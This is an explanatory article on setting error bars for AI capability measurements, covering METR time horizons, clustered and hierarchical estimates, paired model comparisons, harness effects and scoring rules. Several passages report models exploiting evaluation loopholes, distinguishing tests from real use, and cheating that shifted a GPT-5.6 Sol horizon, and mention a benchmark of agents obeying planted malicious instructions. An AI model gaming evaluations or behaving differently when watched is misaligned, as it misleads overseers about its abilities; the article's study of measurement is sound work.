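# Setting error bars on AI capability measurements when the sources disagree

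## What an error bar on an AI test score claims

AI companies and outside evaluators measure what a system can do by giving it tasks and counting its successes. Luck and the choice of tasks both affect the count, so careful testers publish a range around the score, called an error bar. This range matters because many developers have committed to choosing safety measures based on the results of capability tests (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*).

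Suppose a model scores 60% on a 200-question test of programming skill and 75% on another 200-question test of the same skill. The standard error of a score is how far it typically falls from the average that endless repetitions of the measurement would give. For a proportion p on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 3.5 points for the lower score and 3.1 for the higher. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors each way, giving 53% to 67% for one test and 69% to 81% for the other, with no overlap. If both tests drew their questions from one pool, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide in about one in 800 pairs of tests. Someone who wants to know how well the model programs cannot use either range as it stands, because each is calculated from one test and does not account for the other.

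A source is anything that yields a separate estimate of a capability, such as a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), a task suite, a test set-up or a record of real work. A task is one problem with a rule for deciding success, and a run is one attempt by a model at one task. The harness is the software, tools and prompts that testers use to operate the model. A new harness makes a new source even when the model stays the same. In January 2026 METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, enlarged its task suite and also switched from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK AI Security Institute. METR (2026) reported that its estimate for each model changed somewhat.

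### Three kinds of interval

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over repeated samples, would produce intervals containing the true value 95% of the time. The 95% describes how often the method succeeds, not the probability that a particular interval contains the true value.

People usually want a statement about the case at hand, and a Bayesian credible interval gives them one. The analyst starts with a prior, which is a distribution of belief about the value before seeing the data, and updates it on the results. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the updated belief. With a prior that treats every success rate as equally likely, 120 right answers out of 200 give a credible interval of about 53% to 67%, which matches the confidence interval to the nearest percentage point. The two intervals can differ more when there are few data or when the prior contains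 substantial information about the value.

A prediction interval is a range for the next measurement, so it has to allow for the error in that measurement as well as the error in the first. For a fresh test of 200 questions from the same pool, the two errors combine to 4.9 points, and the 95% prediction interval is about 50% to 70%. A new score would fall inside the narrower confidence interval only about 83% of the time, even if nothing was wrong with either test. The rival test's 75% is outside the prediction interval too, so sampling luck is a poor explanation for it.

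### What the interval is about

Each of these intervals needs a target quantity, whose value it is meant to contain. Testers often don't say which quantity they mean, and at least three fit the same score.

An error bar on an AI test score can describe uncertainty about one of three quantities. The first is the model's success rate on these exact tasks. The tasks are fixed, so only the variation between runs counts. The second is the success rate on new tasks of the same kind, where chance differences in which tasks were written also count. The third is the capability that several sources were all designed to measure, where the differences between the sources count as well.

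How much the first two differ depends on how consistently a model behaves on a given task. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was often consistent on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third and gave mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated web page of results. Suppose the programming model similarly always solves 45% of the 200 questions, never solves 25%, and solves each of the remaining 30% half the time. Its average is then 60%, and the standard errors are as follows.

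| Target quantity | One run per task | Six runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on these 200 tasks | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Success rate on new tasks of the same kind | 3.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Capability that both tests aim at (average of the two scores) | 7.5 points | 7.5 points, if the gap stays at 15 |

Repeating the runs more than halves the error for these exact tasks but barely reduces it for new ones, because every run uses the same 200 questions. The 7.5 points in the bottom row come from the disagreement between 60% and 75%. Even that figure understates the uncertainty, because two sources are too few to estimate well how much a third might differ. Statisticians call the spread of the sources' true values, excluding sampling error, between-source variance.

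Averaging the two percentages also assumes that a point on one test represents the same improvement as a point on the other, which is hard to defend. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of warming. If Lewis is right, it is unclear how much capability a point on the shared scale represents, in addition to the uncertainty shown by the interval's width.

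### The 50% time horizon

With its main measurement, METR tries to find a better unit. It times skilled people on tasks drawn mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then reports each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The method borrows from item response theory, which uses statistical models to relate a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty to the chance of a right answer. Item response theory ordinarily estimates difficulty from the answers, but Kwa and colleagues use human working time instead.

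The formula is

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon and β sets how fast p falls as tasks lengthen. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. METR puts h for GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes. A β of 0.6 is reasonable because it reproduces Kwa and colleagues' finding that horizons at 80% reliability are roughly five times shorter than those at 50%. The formula then gives an 80% chance of success on a 27-minute task, 50% at 2 hours 17 minutes, 35% at twice that length and 25% at eight hours.

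*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), uses an equivalent formula, log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t, which gives h = 2^(α/β). It also defines the horizon without assuming a particular curve, as the human length at which the model's average success rate, taken over all tasks of that length in a specified collection, crosses one half. The logistic curve is a way to estimate that length. Because the collection is part of the definition, there is no value to estimate unless the collection is named.

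This matters because METR has changed its collection of tasks twice. The first set, TH1 (March 2025), had 170 tasks, ranging from single steps that take a person a second to projects that take around 30 hours. TH1.1 (January 2026) had 228. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced TH2 in November 2026. The update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Horizons on TH1 and TH2 have the same name and unit, but they are crossing points over different sets of tasks.

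In a note for METR, one of the 2025 paper's main authors explained how to read the error bar for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The model's horizon on the older suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculated the interval with a bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate many times on randomly redrawn data. The lower limit means that 2.5% of the redraws gave a horizon under 1 hour 49 minutes. The author said they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

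That interval, though wide, covers only new tasks of the same kind. The horizon on other kinds of work can lie far outside it. The same note puts horizons on visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those on software tasks. Real research work is another example. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. That places the 50% point at a few hours or less. METR had been warning since May, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that its suite could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

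The OpenAI and METR figures come from different models, tasks and ways of judging success, so each could be accurate for what it measures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam takes the gap between them as proof that the benchmark charts mislead. He has good reason to say that nobody should read METR's horizon as a forecast for messy work inside a company, but the data don't show that the charts are wrong.

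### Errors that more data does not remove

A standard error measures only sampling error, the part of the error that varies at random from one repetition to the next. It shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so using four times as many questions cuts the programming test's standard error from 3.5 points to 1.7. Systematic error shifts every repetition in the same direction, so adding questions doesn't reduce it.

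Extra questions can even make the published interval less trustworthy. Suppose the wording of the programming test lowers the model's score by 5 points, however many questions the test has. With 200 questions, the nominal 95% interval would contain the model's real success rate about 70% of the time. With 800, that falls to less than 20%, because the interval is narrower but still centered about 5 points too low.

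Question wording is one source of systematic error. Nathanael Jo and Ashia Wilson of MIT (2026, *Position*) treat the observed score on a question as the true score plus random error and three shifts, which come from the phrasing, settings such as temperature (which controls how random the model's output is), and context such as the system prompt. They point out that benchmarks usually phrase each question in only one way. Because the same people or procedure produces all the questions, the questions share habits of style, and there is no reason to expect the shifts from phrasing to cancel out. An evaluator can turn part of this systematic error into sampling error by rewriting each question several times and averaging over the versions. This assumes that the rewritten versions resemble the phrasings people would naturally use, but nobody can observe the full range of those phrasings.

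Human working times are a second example, and both kinds of error have been estimated for them. METR's calculation treats each task's human time as exact, but that time is the geometric mean of a few successful attempts, and for 29% of the TH1.1 tasks it is an expert's estimate, as Nguyen and Fithian report. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates how this uncertainty affects the horizons. Random uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%, while a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis is a pseudonymous forum post with code written almost entirely by AI, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The difference in size is still plausible, because random errors in the times of more than 200 tasks largely cancel and a shared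 error does not.

Shared errors distort comparisons less. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, and the growth from one model to the next is unaffected. ErnestScribbler found that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried.

Some systematic errors come from how the model behaves under test. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), states that models distinguish test settings from real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, more commonly than they did a year earlier. A model that finds a flaw in the scoring program will keep succeeding however many times the test is run. METR runs each task six times and has reviewers check suspicious successes by hand, but only the review addresses this error.

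### Defining the capability first

Each systematic error described above is a difference between the measured score and an assumed true score. Jo and Wilson argue that most AI evaluations include no definition of that true score. They contrast these evaluations with the case of an algorithm that screens for a rare disease. Its purpose is agreed, so it is easy to see that plain accuracy is a bad measure, because a program that declared every patient healthy would score very well. A general-purpose model has no such agreed purpose, and a broad benchmark mixes recall, language and several kinds of reasoning in a single question. Treating the resulting percentage as evidence of capability assumes a theory of how capability produces answers.

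Most evaluators assume classical test theory, usually without saying so. In that theory, a score is a true score plus random error that averages to zero, and capability is the average success rate over the questions. In item response theory, capability is a hidden ability that is more likely to produce right answers on easy questions than on hard ones. The choice of theory can determine whether two sources disagree. In the simplest version of item response theory, success depends only on ability minus difficulty. A score of 60% means ability exceeds difficulty by 0.4 units, and 75% means it does so by 1.1 units. If the questions on the second programming test are 0.7 units easier, both scores correspond to the same ability, but the 15-point gap remains under classical test theory.

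To test whether such choices matter in practice, Jo and Wilson scored seven small open models on eight sets of questions under four theories. The classical and item-response theories generally ranked the models the same way, but the estimates were less stable. One model had equal accuracy on two sets but a lower estimated ability on one of them, because its questions were easier. The other two theories describe capability as a profile of separate skills. They gave markedly different scores for social reasoning from identical answers, since one of them allowed some of the failures to be attributed to missing world knowledge. The experiment covers short language tasks and provides little direct evidence about agents that work for hours. It does suggest that the definition of capability matters less for ranking models than for estimating the distances between them, which are what error bars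 describe.

The authors ask evaluators to publish an "Evaluation Card" that answers four questions:

1. What does a higher score mean?
2. Do the tasks have a structure, such as separate skills, and what is it?
3. Which sources of variation did the evaluator average over, and which did the evaluator hold fixed?
4. Do the conclusions survive under other plausible theories of capability?

The third answer bears most directly on the width of an interval. If the two programming tests had been published with that answer, readers would know whether each error bar allowed for rewording or a change of harness, or only for chance variation across 200 questions.

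One objection Jo and Wilson consider comes from researchers who regard benchmarks as engineering tools, valued for being quick and standard, and who accept some vagueness about what is being measured. Jo and Wilson reply that this use is legitimate but still rests on assumptions about which variation is noise, and that stating those assumptions need not slow anyone down. The objection seems largely right for a team comparing two versions of its own model on one test, but it is weaker when the team publishes the score as a claim about what the model can do.

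Other researchers care only whether a test predicts results in real use, and see little point in theories of hidden ability. The authors reply that the two aims complement each other. One could object more strongly that success in real use is itself a definition of capability and needs the same care. For example, OpenAI put its agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. A company with a different mix of jobs would therefore get a different overall success rate for "research work" from the same agents.

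## Calculating the interval within one benchmark

Once evaluators decide what a score should describe, they can calculate a range for it from one benchmark's results. If it should describe performance on new tasks of the same kind, the range must account for the choice of tasks and for random variation between runs.

### Tasks and runs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two by treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Let pᵢ be the model's chance of success on task i, and suppose the evaluator runs each of n tasks K times. The share of successes on task i equals pᵢ plus an error from the luck of the runs. A single run has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the average of K runs has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K. This error averages to zero on every task, easy or hard, so it is uncorrelated with pᵢ and the two variances add. Averaging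 over n independent tasks divides the total by n:

variance of the score = [Var(p) + mean of p(1 − p)/K] / n.

The standard error is the square root of the score's variance. For example, if the variance between tasks is 0.15 and the mean p(1 − p) is 0.10, the model scores 50%, because the two always add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average success rate.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
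|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 8 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | unlimited | 3.9 points |
| 154 | 1 | 4.0 points |
| 800 | 1 | 1.8 points |

Eight runs on each of 100 tasks give the same precision as one run on each of 154 tasks. Repeating runs on the same 100 tasks leaves Var(p) unchanged, so the error cannot fall below 3.9 points without adding tasks.

Repeating runs can still be a better use of the budget than adding tasks when tasks are expensive to make. For a fixed budget, the most precise design runs each task K = √[(cost of a task / cost of a run) × (mean of p(1 − p) / Var(p))] times. With the variances above, eight runs per task is best if making a task costs about 96 times as much as running it once.

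Miller recommends averaging the runs on each task, then calculating the standard error from the 100 task averages, which gives the correct value of 4.0 points. A common mistake is to treat all 800 runs as separate questions, which gives a standard error of only 1.8 points.

The relative size of the two variances differs from test to test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a summary of a report by the US standards institute, compares two sets of puzzles on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The results varied more between questions on word problems about tables, and more between runs of the same question when the models judged whether arguments were valid. Extra runs would therefore make the score on the arguments more precise, to a greater extent than the score on the tables.

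Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to remove run-to-run variation. He considers a true/false test on which the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At zero temperature the model always gives its likelier answer, so every chance below one half becomes 0 and every chance above it becomes 1. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is no more precise than before, and averaging several runs no longer helps. In another of his examples, zero temperature also raises the expected score from 67% to 75%.

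If the target is the success rate on exactly these tasks, Var(p) drops out of the formula. NIST calls this success rate "benchmark accuracy" and the rate on similar questions "generalized accuracy". On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the usual formula made the intervals for benchmark accuracy much wider than necessary.

### Related questions

Dividing by n is justified only if the tasks are independent draws, and in many benchmarks they are not. A reading test may have 15 questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will tend to miss several of them. Clustered standard errors, which Miller borrowed from the social sciences, account for this correlation. The evaluator subtracts the average score from each question's score, adds up these deviations within each group, squares each group's total, sums the squares and divides by n². The square root of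 the result is the standard error. If a model tends to get the questions in a group all right or all wrong, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. If the scores within a group are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel and the standard error is close to what the ordinary formula gives.

The correction can be large. For an Anthropic model on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller's standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which poses each of 250 mathematics questions in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it hardly changed.

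If the questions come in equal groups of m, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two scores from the same group. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Suppose the 100 tasks above form 20 families of five, with a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is then 3, so the standard error with eight runs per task rises from 4.0 to 7.0 points, and the benchmark is as informative as 33 independent tasks.

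Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how sampling fewer question templates affects score variation on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school mathematics question from a template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a small mathematics model's score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With the 100 problems split into ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about as wide, so it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

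Clustered methods use the groups in the sample to estimate how much groups differ, so they need a fair number of groups. Qiu tried a bootstrap that redraws whole templates, and with ten templates its intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, whose programming tasks come from 12 software repositories, the same approach produced intervals that contained the true score 53% of the time when all 40 tasks in the sample came from two repositories, and 0% of the time when they came from one.

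Qiu estimates the correlation from other data and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For SWE-bench, the public results of ten earlier systems were enough to make this estimate. The widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on both benchmarks. Coverage was lower for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, and fell to 76% with ten templates. The loss of precision from clustering also varies a good deal. SWE-bench tasks from one repository are only weakly correlated, so 40 tasks from two repositories still gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

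### Small tests

The multiplier of 1.96 in the usual 95% interval comes from the normal distribution, which the average of many independent results approximately follows. With few results the approximation is poor, especially when the score is near 0% or 100%. A model that solves 19 of 20 tasks gets an interval from 85% to 105%. A model that solves all 20 gets an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval has no width.

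Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for models with known success rates. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% CLT-based interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests had lower coverage. The ordinary bootstrap also covered the true rate less than 95% of the time. In the extreme case where a model answers all 20 questions correctly, every resample also contains 20 successes, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

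For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend one of two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate θ that satisfies

|observed rate − θ| ≤ 1.96 √(θ(1 − θ)/n).

The standard error depends on the candidate rate instead of the observed one, so it stays above zero even when the model solves every task. The interval is 84% to 100% for 20 successes out of 20, and 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20. The Bayesian replacement is a credible interval that treats all success rates as equally likely beforehand. After S successes out of n, it is the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution. For 20 out of 20, the credible interval also begins at 84%.

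The normal approximation may be good enough for most published benchmarks. For a score near 50% on several hundred independent questions, using one of the replacements instead hardly matters. The choice does matter for a score on the ten longest tasks in a suite, or for a model that fails nearly every task. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the approximation works when its assumptions hold, but point out that it is hard to tell in advance how many questions are enough, and that the replacements are just as easy to calculate.

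Both replacements assume one run per task and independent tasks. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small tests with grouped questions, both replacements and clustered standard errors had less than 95% coverage, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups reached it.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

Such a model describes families, tasks and runs together. In a simple version, the model's chance of success on task i of family j satisfies

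log(p/(1 − p)) = μ + fⱼ + tᵢ.

Here μ sets the general level of success, fⱼ is how much easier or harder than usual the family is for this model, and tᵢ is how much easier or harder the task is than is usual for its family. The analyst assumes that the f and t values come from two normal distributions of unknown spread, puts priors on μ and the two spreads, and updates all of them on the results. A simulation then draws many plausible sets of values. To get an interval for new tasks of the same kind, the analyst calculates the average success rate implied by each set and takes the middle 95%.

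The hierarchical estimate for each family also uses results from the other families. If a family has two tasks and the model fails both, the ordinary estimate for that family is 0%. The hierarchical estimate lies between 0% and the overall average, and is closer to the average when families differ little.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) built *HiBayES*, a framework of this kind, at the UK AI Security Institute because advanced evaluations often have this nested structure and are expensive to run. Its software works directly on logs from Inspect, the Institute's testing tool. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses hierarchical Bayesian estimation to test whether stopping a test early changes its conclusions. It compares full runs of 2,000 trials with shortened ones, item by item, and pools the comparisons.

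NIST's 2026 report uses generalized linear mixed models, which have the same layered structure but do not require priors. With data from 22 language models, the mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging. They also estimated each question's difficulty, and on GPQA-Diamond these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels.

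The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as a normal distribution of difficulties. Analysts can check some of these against the data, but two or three families are too few for much of a check. In a Bayesian model, the prior then largely determines the spread between families, and therefore the width of the interval. Earlier results like those Qiu used would be a reasonable basis for that prior. The choice between Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods is partly a matter of taste. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses a non-Bayesian approach but concedes that one of its own recommended intervals is evidence for the Bayesian one.

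### METR's hierarchical bootstrap

METR's time horizon is a point on a fitted curve, so it has no simple variance formula. METR instead calculates the interval with a bootstrap that follows the same three levels. The suite has about 230 tasks, grouped into about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. METR gives the usual number of runs per task as eight in a March 2026 note and six on its results page.

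The families differ in size, so METR gives each task a weight of 1/√(family size). A family of 16 tasks then has a total weight of 4, compared with 16 if every task counted equally and 1 if every family did. By the design-effect formula, 16 tasks with a correlation of 0.2 provide as much information as four independent ones, so the weighting is a reasonable compromise for moderately similar tasks. METR found that removing the weights changed its horizons by less than 10%.

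The procedure for one AI model is as follows.

1. Draw 80 families at random from the 80, putting each back after drawing it. Some appear more than once, and about 37% do not appear.
2. Within each family drawn, redraw its tasks in the same way.
3. Within each task drawn, redraw its runs, which gives a new success rate S.
4. Recalculate the family-size weights w for the redrawn data.
5. Refit the logistic curve by choosing the horizon h and slope β that maximize the sum of w[S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)] over the tasks, where p is the success rate that the curve predicts.
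6. Record h, repeat the whole procedure many times, and sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

The limits are percentiles, so they can be at different distances from the estimate. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the older suite, the estimate was 2.7 times the lower limit, and the upper limit was 4.2 times the estimate. Few tasks were long enough to put an upper bound on the horizon, so a redraw that omits some of the model's failures on those tasks can produce a much longer one.

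The interval covers chance in the choice of families, tasks and runs. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in both directions. Redrawing at every level counts some of this chance twice, because a family's results already vary with its tasks and runs. For a simple average over families of three tasks each (about METR's mean), with a correlation of 0.3 between tasks in the same family, redrawing tasks as well as families widens the interval by about 14%. If horizons behave similarly, double counting makes their intervals too wide rather than too narrow.

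A shortage of long tasks has the opposite effect, because bootstraps with few groups tend to give intervals that are too narrow. Eighty families are plenty by the standard of Qiu's experiments, but a horizon depends mainly on tasks near the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and for the strongest models only a few families contain tasks that long.

The procedure assumes everything else is correct, including the human working times, the shape of the logistic curve and the scoring. It also keeps the harness fixed, so the interval doesn't account for a switch like the one that came with TH1.1. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) notes that standard intervals also don't account for the choice of the model that grades the answers. A redraw also can't include tasks longer than the suite's maximum of about 30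 hours.

### Comparing two models

Often the question is which of two models is better, and the data can answer it more precisely than they can give either model's score. When both models attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard selection lowers both scores, and much of that error disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Miller therefore recommends taking the difference between the models on each task and calculating the standard error of those differences. The variance is

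Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance measures how far the two scores' errors move together.

Suppose one model scores 50% and another 58% on the same 100 tasks, with eight runs per task and the variances used earlier. Each score has a standard error of 4.0 points, so the 95% intervals overlap, at 42% to 58% and 50% to 66%. If the models had attempted separate sets of tasks, the 95% interval for the difference would be −3 to 19 points. Since they attempted the same tasks, the standard error of the difference also depends on how strongly their success rates are correlated across tasks. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 2.9 points and the interval is 2 to 14 points, which excludes zero, so the second model is better by the usual standard of evidence. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval would just include zero.

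Checking whether two intervals overlap is therefore a poor test of whether two models differ. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) advises evaluators to declare a difference only when the intervals do not overlap, which in this example would require a gap of almost 16 points. The paired calculation with a correlation of 0.8 requires a gap of 6 points. Even if the models were tested on separate sets of tasks, the overlap rule would falsely report a difference between equal models only about 0.6% of the time, instead of the usual 5%, so it misses many real differences.

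Even with pairing, small tests have little power to detect small differences. Miller calculates that an evaluator needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, assuming a correlation of 0.5 and no variation between runs. With the 100 tasks above and a correlation of 0.8, the smallest difference an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting is about 8 points. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by an international network of government bodies that test AI, recommends such power calculations and a diverse set of test items, but excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

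METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so its published intervals do not use pairing. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* (2026) argues that METR's test fails to tell GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet apart, because their intervals overlap substantially even though Sonnet was obviously more capable. A reply to the post, apparently from METR's staff, says that the intervals are wide largely because of uncertainty about the task suite, and that differences between models are generally significant.

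Two models' horizons can differ even if their separate intervals overlap. To test for a difference, an analyst can draw one sample of task families and tasks, refit both models' curves to it, and record the ratio of the two horizons. Repeating this many times and taking percentiles of the ratios gives an interval for how many times longer one horizon is than the other. If that interval excludes 1, the models differ.

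The ratio of two models' horizons is much better known than the horizons themselves only when the same tasks are hard for both models. This is only partly true of Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. On four machine-learning research tasks in METR's suite, Opus 4.5 succeeded in between 0% and 50% of its runs and Opus 4.6 in between 86% and 100%. A redraw that includes more of these tasks pushes the two horizons apart, so pairing doesn't remove that part of the uncertainty.

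## Finding out why two measurements disagree

When two sources give different results for the same model, the evaluator can change one condition at a time and measure how much of the gap each change explains. This is similar to pairing, which keeps the tasks the same while the model changes. Once a cause is known, the evaluator should correct for it or report two separate figures. Only disagreement that remains unexplained should widen the interval.

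The model scored 60% and 75% on the two earlier programming tests, and while the gap was unexplained, the average had a standard error of 7.5 points. Suppose the second test lets the model run its code before submitting an answer and the first does not. The evaluator repeats the first test with code execution allowed, and the score rises to 68%. Chance alone would produce a gap of 7 points or more about 12% of the time, so the remaining gap needs no further explanation. The average is now 71.5%, and if both tests use the same kind of question, its standard error is about 2.3 points. The target is also clearer, because both scores now measure programming with code execution allowed.

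Any two tests differ in some way, so a difference counts as a cause of their disagreement only when a rerun or a rescoring shows how much of the gap it produces. Tests that agree are worth some checking too, since errors in opposite directions can cancel.

### Harness

When METR moved from Vivaria to Inspect, it ran five models on the TH1 tasks in both harnesses. METR reported these 50% horizons:

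| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | +5% |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min | −7% |

Both harnesses used the same tasks, so the heavy overlap between each model's two 95% intervals is weak evidence that the harnesses agree. METR therefore ran a paired t-test, a significance test on the task-by-task differences in success rate. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference. If the harness had no effect and the five tests were independent, two or more significant results would occur about 2% of the time.

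Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed by about as much as GPT-4o's, but its difference was not significant. This is probably because a strong model's horizon depends on a few long tasks, so a few different outcomes can change it a lot, while the t-test averages over the whole suite. The change in horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether the harness matters.

METR also compared the scores task by task. Scores were higher in Vivaria on 51 tasks and higher in Inspect on 31. Only three tasks differed significantly, and METR found no pattern among the outliers. It thinks GPT-4o and o3 probably account for most of the imbalance.

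The effect of a harness can also depend on the tasks. METR tested three of the models on the enlarged suite in both harnesses. On the old suite, o3's time horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. On the enlarged suite, it was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. Moving from the old suite in Vivaria to the enlarged suite in Inspect therefore raised the horizon by 25 minutes. If the harness changes first, it lowers the horizon by 16 minutes and the new tasks then raise it by 41. If the tasks change first, they raise it by 22 minutes and the harness adds 3. The tasks have the larger effect in either order, which fits METR's conclusion that the harness explains a relatively small share of its revisions. But no single correction for the harness would suit both suites.

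On other tests the harness matters far more. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, which is the text it can draw on at any moment. OpenAI describes a similar effect for the earlier GPT-5.6, whose ARC-AGI-3 scores improved with settings that retained its earlier reasoning and enabled compaction, which condenses a long session so that it still fits in the context.

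The average of Astra's two scores, 81%, doesn't measure its performance in either setup. The foundation treats the Standard score as the like-for-like one, so that score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models. An evaluator who wants to know what Astra can do with its developer's tools needs the higher score. The two scores measure different things, so it makes sense to publish both and name the harness used for each.

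### Scoring rule

How evaluators score the attempts can matter as much as how they run them. In June 2026, METR measured the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. METR did not consider the results robust.

Every simple rule for scoring runs in which the model cheated has a weakness. Counting such a run as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which nobody has shown. Counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it did not demonstrate. Leaving it out assumes that cheating is unrelated to difficulty, which is false if the model cheats mostly on tasks it cannot solve. For a user who wants honest work, failure is the right label. For an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do, the best remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the task.

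If a rerun is impossible, the evaluator can report the lowest and highest scores that the unusable results allow. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safety, or Just Capability?* for InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads. The share of output that the scoring program could use ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models. They calculated each model's score from its usable output, then recalculated it with every unusable output counted as safe and again with every one counted as a successful attack. If the model with 38.7% usable output resisted 90% of the attacks in its usable output, its limits would be 35% and 96%, and more runs of the same kind would not narrow that range.

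A scoring rule can also change the ranking of models when their answers stay the same. R-Judge, another test in the same study, asks a model to label stored records of agents' behavior as safe or unsafe. Its official score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to π, the share of records that really are unsafe, so

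F1 = 2π/(1 + π).

In R-Judge π is 0.527, which gives the program a score of 0.690. Wang and colleagues scored 21 models, and five did worse than the program, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Under balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, the program scores only 0.5. When two teams publish different rankings from R-Judge, the easiest check is whether they used the same metric.

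### Faulty tasks

A scoring rule can be sensible in general and still fail on particular tasks. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The research institute Epoch AI (2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that the audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of those problems had test cases that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

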